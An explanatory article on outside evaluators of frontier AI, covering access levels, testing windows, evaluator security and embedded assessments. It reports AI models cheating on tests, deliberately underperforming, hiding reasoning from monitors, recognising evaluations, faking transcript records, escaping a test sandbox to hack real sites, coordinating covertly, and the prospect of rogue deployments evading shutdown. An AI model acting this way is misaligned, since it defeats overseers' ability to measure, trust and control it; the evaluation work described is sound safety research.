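# Independent and Academic Evaluators of Frontier AI

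## Who tests AI models from outside and what the tests are

Outside evaluators of frontier AI test the most capable general-purpose AI models without working for the companies that build them or for a government. These companies, which include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, are called frontier developers. The evaluators are a small number of nonprofits, university groups and specialist firms. They can test a model before its release mostly because the developer lets them, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

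### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chatbot could help someone grow a dangerous virus. She writes a few hundred questions about problems in virology laboratories, each with an answer that working virologists agree on. She puts every question to the model several times, marks the answers, and compares the score with virologists' scores on the same questions. The score measures only how well the model answers those questions under those test conditions. She still has to argue from it whether a person with bad intentions would get further with the model than without it.

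Testers run these tests because a model's design does not reveal its abilities. Developers train a language model to predict the next word of a text, and researchers cannot easily foresee which tasks it will then be able to do, according to *Why Evaluate Large Language Models?*, an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

The virology questions are a capability test, which aims to find the most a model can do. Testers therefore try to draw out the model's best performance with tools, better prompts or extra attempts, a process called elicitation. They also want a "helpful-only" version of the model, one without its trained refusals, because a refusal can hide knowledge that a determined user might still extract. Outside teams testing OpenAI's models for hacking and biology skills have had access to versions with and without safeguards, according to OpenAI's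 *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

A behaviour test examines what a model tends to do when it could do several things. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that models answered more cautiously and reasoned longer and more critically when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. A capability score would not reveal this difference, which could also skew evaluators' results if models mistake them for lab staff.

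In a safeguard test, the tester takes the model as the public gets it and tries to extract the virus instructions despite its refusals and any filters the company has added. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes capability tests and safeguard tests (which it calls "mitigations assessments") as two stages of one process. Testing capability first makes sense because a model's refusals to discuss viruses hardly matter if it can't provide useful information about them.

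An audit checks a company's claims or practices against a stated standard and ends in a conclusion others can rely on. An auditor might never query the model. If a company's safety policy promises to test every new model for biological risk before release, for example, the auditor might go through records and interview staff to find out whether the company kept that promise. Press coverage tends to call everyone in this field an auditor, which makes the field sound more settled than it is. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reported that auditing in the full sense it described, with deep access to confidential information, did not yet exist. The closest examples it cited were a few early cases, such as a review by the nonprofit METR of Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

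### Who sets the questions

A developer's own staff test a model first and have the fullest access to it. The people who test it next are all called "external", though the terms they work on vary widely.

In describing its outside testing, OpenAI distinguishes independent evaluations from expert probing. In independent evaluations, outside teams apply their own methods to an early version of a model and reach their own conclusions. For GPT-5, these covered long stretches of unsupervised work, deception, planning laboratory experiments, and hacking. In expert probing, specialists use the model and fill in a structured survey. In one case, a panel of biology experts tried out their own scenarios on a helpful-only model and scored how much it would help a novice. OpenAI chose the question and used the answers in its own assessment, so this work is closer to contracting than to independent evaluation.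 The same is true of most paid red teaming, in which people attack a model's safeguards on the developer's behalf.

Unlike a contractor, an outsider in the strict sense controls the question, the method and the conclusion. Payment does not determine which of the two an evaluator is, and neither does the type of organisation, since one firm can do both kinds of work in the same year. The effort can also vary widely. An expert who comes in to probe a model may spend about ten hours on it, while a specialist team may have spent thousands of hours building its tests.

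Sometimes a developer designs and runs a test itself and asks outsiders to review it. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone could download and retrain, OpenAI retrained it to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. OpenAI then asked outsiders to review the methods and results over several weeks rather than repeat the experiment, because it said few organisations beyond the major labs have the infrastructure to do so. The reviewers' comments changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest.

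Readers often cannot tell from the published record which arrangement produced a given result. The usual place to look is the system card, the document a developer issues alongside a new model. Brundage and colleagues found that these cards sometimes mention outside evaluators without naming them or detailing their methods.

### The outsiders

The best-known evaluators are small research organisations, most of them nonprofits, and each has a speciality. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. For years it mainly measured how much agents can do. Its "time horizon" measure is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes about half the time. More recently it has studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and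 whether anyone could detect and contain them. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and also investigates incidents.

Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. A related worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Signs of either may appear only in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI reports that it let several outside teams read GPT-5's chain of thought. SecureBio works on biological risk and built the Virology Capabilities Test, which resembles the example above. Transluce studies how models behave and builds tools for studying them. Epoch AI runs benchmarks, standard sets of problems for comparing models, and tracks the computing power and cost behind the models.

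University groups mostly test models that are already on the market, so they rarely need a developer's permission to publish. Stanford researchers built HELM, which runs many companies' models through the same set of tests. A Princeton group does something similar for agents and records what each run costs. Other academics study companies more than models. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Krywko that he has audited around 30 AI companies.

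The firms tend to focus on security. Irregular measures how well models can hack and has published an assessment of GPT-5. Gray Swan runs contests in which the public tries to break models' safeguards. Faculty, a British company owned by the consultancy Accenture, has tested models for the UK government. EquiStamp builds and runs custom tests. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios about a request for a "hard mode" version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which a model would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Large contractors such as Booz Allen also do evaluations, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained to Curi that many evaluations measure only performance and omit things like how often a model writes insecure code.

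Government institutes, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, run many of the same tests but answer to a state. They have had some of the deepest access to unreleased models. Nine countries and the European Union share their methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which they set up under another name in November 2024.

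### Why use outsiders, and why not rely on them

Developers have an interest in the results of their own tests. A company that has spent heavily on a model wants to release it before its rivals release theirs, and it pays the people who judge whether the model is safe. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or to sign off early. They also describe groupthink, in which a close-knit team can stop voicing doubts without anyone ordering it to. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, said that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves" at a university workshop summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

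The public also cannot see the evidence. Some of it, such as how a model might help make a weapon, should stay secret, and much of the rest takes an expert to interpret, so somebody has to examine it on the public's behalf. An outsider who works with several developers can also compare them, which no developer's own team can do.

*Frontier AI Auditing* has many authors who work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and similar bodies, which stand to gain from more outside testing, so its case deserves slightly less weight. Its clearest examples of testers finding faults that a developer then fixed before release come from the British and American government institutes. The evidence for private evaluators is thinner. The gpt-oss reviewers changed a procedure, and in November 2026 METR published an assessment of how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development. NPR's *OpenAI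 announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessment set off calls for new regulation.

Outside evaluators know less about a system than its developers do. They have a fraction of the developer's computing power, staff and specialised tools, and usually far less time. Chiodo told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Chiodo would also want an audit team to match the development team role for role, because a role with no counterpart among the auditors goes unexamined, but no small nonprofit can staff a team like that.

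How much this matters depends on what the test found. If an outsider gets a model to do something dangerous, that shows the model can do it, however little the tester knew about the system beforehand. A failed attempt shows much less, because a better-equipped team might have succeeded. The worst behaviour a test finds is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. Outside tests are therefore better at contradicting a company's claim of safety than at confirming one. The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, presents outside assessment largely as a way to confirm what developers have already concluded.

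### From GPT-4 to September 2026

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) to a few outside teams, including ARC Evals, which later became METR. The concern at the time was self-replication. *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview with an evaluator in Asterisk, sets the threshold for danger at a model that could plausibly replicate itself on its own if no human resisted, and treats models smaller than GPT-4 as no concern at all. ARC Evals tested Anthropic's Claude 2 a few months later, but seems to have had no early access to any other model for the rest of the year.

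According to TIME, President Biden said in October 2023 that companies must share "rigorous independent test results" with the government. An executive order that month required the US standards agency to write testing guidelines, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had meanwhile told TIME that the organisation would probably become less sure of its assessments as models improved.

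Outside testing of AI models has grown. Apollo Research published a report on OpenAI's o1, METR and Irregular did the same for GPT-5, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Several evaluators formed the AI Evaluator Forum, which issued a first standard for outside evaluations, AEF-1. But a survey of the field by Brundage and colleagues at the end of 2025 found that most evaluators still had only the access any customer has, and those with early access rarely had more than a few weeks.

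By July 2026 some testers were telling Axios that the time they had to test models had shrunk from weeks to days. That same month, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a safety test. METR helped investigate the break-in, which made the usual practice of bringing in outside testers shortly before public release look badly timed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal testing, before its release. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access like an employee's, and on the 29th six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes an independent external auditor, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

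## Levels of access to a model

To test a model before its release, an outside evaluator needs the developer to provide a way to use the model, information about how it was built and protected, and time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) ranks the possible arrangements for each. More access of any kind lets an evaluator find more, but it usually increases the risk to the developer.

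### Sending queries

A tester who waits for a model's release gets the same access as any customer, so the developer doesn't have to reveal anything extra. But refusals and filters hide the model's full capabilities, and rate limits may keep the tester from running enough trials for a reliable score. Anything dangerous the tester finds is also already available to the public.

At the next level, the developer gives testers private access before release, lifts the usual limits and ideally switches off the filters on inputs and outputs. It may also supply earlier checkpoints. This is still black-box access, because testers see only the model's inputs and outputs. A team with a set of virology questions can use them to measure the model's knowledge of the subject while the developer still has time to act on the results.

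Even with unlimited queries, a team can test only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so its results depend on its skill at elicitation. Backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off, are especially hard to find by querying because the model behaves normally unless a tester happens on the trigger.

Queries also carry some risk for the developer. Someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train a copy on them, a technique called distillation. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study from the British defence think tank RUSI, rates the risk of theft through query access as medium and the risk that such access helps someone get around the safeguards as high. Its example of distillation is OpenAI's statement in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have copied OpenAI's models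 through automated querying. But OpenAI was complaining about abuse of its ordinary interface, so shutting out evaluators would do little to prevent similar copying.

### Reading the reasoning and removing the refusals

An evaluator with access to a model's raw chain of thought may be able to tell whether the model got a virology question wrong because it didn't know the answer, decided to refuse, or answered badly on purpose. The answer alone doesn't show this. METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming deliberately, and also exposed many cases of cheating.

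Detecting cheating can greatly change an evaluation's result. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, with access to its raw chain of thought, and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had run in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, but considered neither figure a robust measurement.

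The reasoning is only useful if the model writes down what matters. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model managed to deliberately underperform on evaluations without being caught. Testers will therefore probably learn less from the chains of thought of newer models than they did from GPT-5's.

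Access to a helpful-only model removes a different obstacle, the trained refusals. Testers can also compare it with the version customers will use to measure how much protection the safeguards add. OpenAI gave METR two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, the final checkpoint and one it called "railfree". Removing refusals doesn't reveal an ability if the model is holding back for another reason, or if the tester never finds the prompt that elicits it.

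The developer's risk changes at this level of access because the tester now has a model more dangerous than the product. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to assist with a cyberattack. Someone who stole an honest evaluator's password could do the same.

### Retraining the model and looking inside it

Fine-tuning is further training on examples that the tester chooses. If a model won't answer virology questions, or answers them poorly, a tester can train it on good answers to similar questions and see how far its score rises. This gives a more reliable estimate of the model's maximum ability than prompting does. Fine-tuning matters most for models that customers can retrain themselves, since an attacker could retrain them in the same way.

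Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning as grey-box access, meaning a limited view of the model's workings or limited control over them. Access to log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, is also grey-box. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who can only read outputs needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. With log-probabilities, she can calculate the probability of that answer directly, but only for the exact wording she checks.

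Log-probabilities can also reveal trade secrets, since researchers have used them to work out details of a commercial model's size and design. Fine-tuning produces training data and methods for defeating safeguards, which would help an attacker if they leaked.

The two studies disagree about how serious this is. Charnock and colleagues think grey-box access is unlikely to pose significant security risks and that developers could offer it today. Hurel and colleagues classify fine-tuning as "write" access to a model's internals, which they consider the riskiest kind. Some of the disagreement comes from Hurel and colleagues' broader category, which also covers direct edits to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. If a retrained copy stays on the developer's servers and never reaches customers, it can't corrupt the product. The remaining danger is that the tester, or someone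 who has stolen the tester's credentials, misuses the copy.

With white-box access, testers can examine a model's weights and its activations, the intermediate values it computes as it processes an input. They can train a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the activations whether, for instance, the model is treating a situation as a test. They can also alter the activations while the model runs and see whether its behaviour changes. On models with public weights, researchers have used these methods to find dangerous behaviour that testers missed when they looked only at inputs and outputs.

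Charnock and colleagues reported in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. The evidence for such access therefore comes from open models and from developers' tests of their own systems.

White-box access also carries the most risk for the developer, because anyone who steals the weights has the model. But testers can use white-box methods without holding the weights, either by sending their analysis to the developer's servers through a restricted interface or by working on the developer's premises. Secure enclaves, which are sealed computing environments that protect both sides' secrets, could help too, though they still need to become more efficient for computations this large.

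### The case against black-box testing

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 conference paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, introduced the standard argument that queries are not enough. As Hurel and colleagues summarise it, black-box testers can try only a limited number of inputs, and their own assumptions shape which ones they try. They may also misidentify the cause of a model's behaviour because they don't know how the model was designed. Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to have white-box access and information about the training process and safety controls.

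In 2024 this was largely a complaint about coverage, which better prompts and more queries could partly address. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), a joint piece by Apollo Research and the auditing institute AVERI, raises the problem of evaluation awareness, meaning that some models now recognise that they are being tested. More queries can't fix this, because a model that behaves better whenever it notices a test could pass any number of tests.

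Apollo's main evidence is an experiment it ran with OpenAI on o3. The researchers edited the model's written reasoning and measured how often it then took covert actions. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning. Outsiders with black-box access could not have run this experiment, because they can't edit a model's reasoning partway through.

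The other evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models. Anthropic found written signs of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview 0.8% of the time, but estimated unwritten awareness at 6.5% by analysing the model's activations. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to that awareness, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

Apollo asks for access to at least raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, models with reduced safeguards, and activations. It also asks for parity, meaning that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the developer's own staff used in their tests, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. Apollo tests models for deception and would benefit from all of this. Its evidence shows that a clean black-box result can mislead, but is weaker on whether outsiders with access to activations would reach correct conclusions,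 since they have had little chance to try. Parity seems the easiest demand to defend, because the developer has already built the tools and decided that its own tests need them.

### What the developer tells the tester

Testers can't answer some questions by testing the model. They may need to know what was in the training data, which tools and instructions the finished product will have, what the developer's own tests found, and which safeguards the developer has installed. These are the four kinds of information in Charnock and colleagues' scheme, and a developer can disclose a little or a lot of each. For example, it might answer a few yes-or-no questions about its own tests, describe their methods and sample sizes, or hand over the full reports and transcripts.

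For METR's evaluation of GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and METR says the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. OpenAI also attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. When METR reviewed part of a February 2026 Anthropic risk report, the company gave it a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

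Evaluators have to take most of this on trust. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol had misbehaved inside the company, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught them. But METR warns that if later models seem to misbehave less, they may only have learned to avoid detection. It says a traditional test before release can't rule this out, because doing so takes deep access to the developer's internal systems. That is one reason evaluators now ask for the kind of access an employee has.

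Detailed information can be as sensitive for the developer as the model itself. Hurel and colleagues rate training data as a high risk for "capability reconstruction", in which a rival learns enough about the process to build something similar. An evaluator who works for several developers might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier developer that appeared to have given outsiders more than basic information about training data.

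### Three levels and the word "appropriate"

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which spells out developers' duties under the AI Act, calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define this concretely. It describes three standards that a developer's methods might meet: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues propose one access level for each standard.

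| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, checkpoints, helpful-only version, chain of thought, filters on or off | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks words, and the filters' responses | Adds activations, gradients, custom training methods and full access to the filters |
| Information | Topics in the training data, standing instructions to the model, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | Adds tool settings and descriptions of internal test methods | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and filter thresholds |
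| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates or low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

The researchers based the mapping on their own reading of the Code, which they admit is open to interpretation, and on what developers have made public. They add that following best practice, or even the state of the art, doesn't necessarily satisfy the Code.

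AL1 is also defined inconsistently. Charnock and colleagues call it minimal and say its testers lack time to repeat tests or design new ones. Yet it includes 20 business days, which the same paper elsewhere describes as a long window that makes this work possible. Outside evaluators usually get less than AL1 provides.

Others have begun to use the levels, but not always in the same way. Hurel and colleagues adopt all three but move the raw chain of thought and the model's standing instructions up to AL2. A developer that promised "AL1 access" could therefore mean two different things. Until the definitions are settled, it would be better for a published evaluation to list what the tester received than to give a level.

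### How long testers get

With three weeks or less, a team can run existing benchmarks and try familiar attacks, but usually can't build new tests, adapt its tools to the model or rerun tests that failed. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks and test methods. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, says this much time is often necessary for substantially new systems.

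Most known testing windows are shorter. The figures here come from miclchen's list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which quotes system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model compiled the list and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
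| o1-mini | September 2024 | METR | 12 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most work done in one week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
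| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

GPT-5 is the only model for which pre-release access came close to 20 business days. METR received a first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release, and delivered preliminary results on 1 August. Government testers have not always had more time. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6.

These figures only partly support the complaint some testers made to Axios in July 2026 that their time had shrunk from weeks to days. As early as 2024, METR had only six days with o1-preview. The record is also incomplete, because many developers and evaluators never publish how long a test lasted. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, lists the access METR received but not how long it lasted.

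Evaluators can have less time for useful work than their access dates imply. Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, before the model's release on 5 February. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less testing time than those dates suggest. Apollo expected the experiments to take significant time to develop and decided not to give a formal assessment. Declining was probably more informative than a rushed all-clear, but it left the public without Apollo's view of the model.

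Developers have reasons to keep the testing window short. Staff have to supervise the evaluators, and a long test can delay a release. The model may also change during testing, so that the version tested at the start of a four-week window differs from the one customers get. Deeper access can make up for some of the lost time, since log-probabilities let evaluators reach a statistically solid result with fewer runs. Extra documents help less, because a team with five days won't have time to read them all.

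A developer can also refuse access. Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute before its release in September 2026, though it gave access to similar American organisations, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Nonprofit evaluators have little leverage to secure access if even a government institute can be refused.

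### Security on the evaluator's side

The more access an evaluator has, the more attractive a target it is for thieves. Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, based their study on three workshops and on consultations with individual experts, 39 people in all, including staff from frontier developers. They found some risk at every level of access, and they found that stolen credentials and access that stays open after the work has ended make all the other problems worse.

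Their remedies come mostly from ordinary cybersecurity. They want physical login keys, credentials that expire automatically, and environments that nobody can export data from. They also want developers to check an evaluator's security before granting access.

The risk ratings rest largely on expert judgement, and most of the real cases cited to support them did not involve evaluation. The closest case was in 2023, when Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. The leak is a good argument for keeping weights on the developer's servers, because Meta had given out files that anyone could copy.

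METR has published more than most evaluators about how it protects the information it receives. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives every unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers working on a model's evaluation can see its outputs. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as meeting titles on a room-booking screen, bets on public forecasting sites, or telling someone that METR does not have access to a certain model.

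Because of this secrecy, fewer colleagues can check a result before it goes out, and the people who know most about unreleased models have to be careful what they say publicly about the industry.

METR had these rules in place by February 2026, but attackers exposed gaps in its security twice that spring. In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server that held a key to METR's account for public models. The researcher had used AI to write the app running on the server, and a flaw in the app silently switched off the login check. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for the key, and used about $600,000 worth of model access over three weeks. METR (2026) explains that it was slow to notice because its own tests use huge volumes of queries and because the developer had provided the credits free, so no bill arrived. The researcher had no access to unreleased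 models, which limited the damage.

The second case came closer to what developers fear. In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models began probing METR's public systems and trying to trick its staff into giving up passwords. Over the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query a database that was supposed to hold only results from public models but also contained some sensitive model data. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a bounty. The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw or took anything private.

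This is METR's own account, though an outside security firm helped investigate. METR has since hired a security lead and moved its public services onto separate infrastructure. Both lapses are common, including at larger organisations. But an evaluator that works with several developers holds confidential information from each of them, and usually has far fewer security staff than any one of them.

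In July 2026, Irregular was running hacking exercises on OpenAI models with reduced safeguards. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but it had been set up wrongly and was connected. The fictional target in one exercise happened to share its name with a real website, and OpenAI (2026) says that the model broke into that site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. Irregular also reported related incidents with other developers' models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that reached the internet from, or while dealing with, an outside evaluator's test environment and then entered the systems of three organisations.

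The RUSI study, published two months earlier, is little help with this kind of failure because it deals mainly with people who steal or misuse a model and largely sets aside harm that a model causes by its own actions. An evaluator now has to contain a model with few safeguards as well as keep intruders out. In response, OpenAI promised to review how it handles requests for internet access and lowered safeguards in outside tests. Stricter rules would make another break-in less likely but could also make helpful-only models harder for small evaluators to get.

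## Evaluators working inside AI companies

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assesses four companies rather than a single model. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the AI agents they were using for their own work between 16 February and 16 March. The report examines whether those agents could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

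Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies received a courtesy draft a week before publication but had no right to approve the report.

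METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It assessed the agents' means with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), agents could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. On motive, METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete the tasks or appear to have completed them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. On opportunity, the companies' monitoring systems had caught a lot of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied and an intruder could disable or fool them.

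METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

The terms that persuaded four competitors to take part also limit what readers can learn. Any company could withdraw silently, for any reason, until it approved non-public information for the report, so readers can't rule out that a fifth took part and left. The companies could also redact or anonymise their own information, and METR flagged this only where it thought the missing facts were highly relevant. METR admits that it dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and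 that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It stands by its conclusions but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. The report is much more useful for judging the industry as a whole than for finding out which company has the weakest monitoring.

### What a test before release misses

METR now considers periodic assessments of a company much more promising than assessments of a single model at its public release, at least for the risk of misaligned models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the most complete short explanation of why. A developer's staff often use a model long before customers do, and in that time the model could start a rogue deployment or tamper with its successor. The danger depends partly on the company, for instance on whether its monitors cover every use of the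 model and how staff respond to alarms. Apollo also lists evaluation awareness as a weakness of testing only the final version.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that while OpenAI was training o3 to be more capable, the share of cases in which it wrote about being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20%. A model may later stop writing such thoughts down but still act on them. A tester who gets only the finished version would then see no sign of a problem that was visible midway through training.

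Their remedy is the embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators get nearly the same access as an employee to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. METR piloted the idea in March 2026, when one of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic and found several previously unknown weaknesses in how the company monitors its agents.

### Six days at OpenAI

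The attack on Hugging Face shows what company-level access can add. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June, had already found that the model cheated a great deal. In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Some agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and others used a more persistent internal model. A number of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on those looked for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave messages for one another on the server they installed software from, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

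No test of the model alone would have revealed the problem with that server. An evaluator examining OpenAI's internal systems might have found it, but this is a guess, because Charnock and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who had yet tried to test a developer's security controls on its agents.

After the attack, OpenAI brought in two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to reconstruct what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

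The investigators had planned to spend two days on the premises at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, first to clear up questions about how it had put the data together and then to give them a fuller set of transcripts. Without the extra visits, they would have misread the evidence about who was coordinating the agents' work. They had at first taken "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing on the message board, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent heavily involved in organising the others.

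The investigators still could not query the internal model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board, which OpenAI supplied, and a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from both. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents had faked small parts of the record.

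OpenAI also set the scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period investigated as 7 to 13 July. METR reports that it began on 26 June, though nearly all the transcripts the investigators read were from 7 July or later. OpenAI excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of its own infrastructure, its handling of the investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. It covered the wider story in its own report, published the same day, which the investigators had not seen beforehand. The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did, but must rely on OpenAI's explanation of why it failed to stop them.

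According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that a thorough investigation of such an incident would require investigators to be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. For a deeper inquiry, it suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. The team at OpenAI had long transcripts and helpful staff, but much less access than METR recommends.

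### How to run an embedded assessment

Charnock, who also led the study of access levels, and his co-authors break the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions. The first is which risks to assess. They cover only the risks from a developer's own use of AI, but they want later assessments to cover more.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; security controls and permissions for those agents; model alignment | All three, as a minimum |
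| How do they gather information? | Systems; staff; documents | All three, with the access of employees who do similar risk assessments or of senior alignment researchers |
| How long does it last? | A fixed period; a flexible period; continuously | Continuously, with flexible periods as a stopgap |
| When does it happen? | When the developer chooses; at regular intervals; after certain events; unannounced | All the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
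| What terms apply? | Access rights; security rules; evaluator independence; legal protections | Settle all four in advance |
| What becomes public? | Nothing; the fact that a review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular; a senior employee; the board or a similar body; the government | A named senior employee, then the board, and in time the government |

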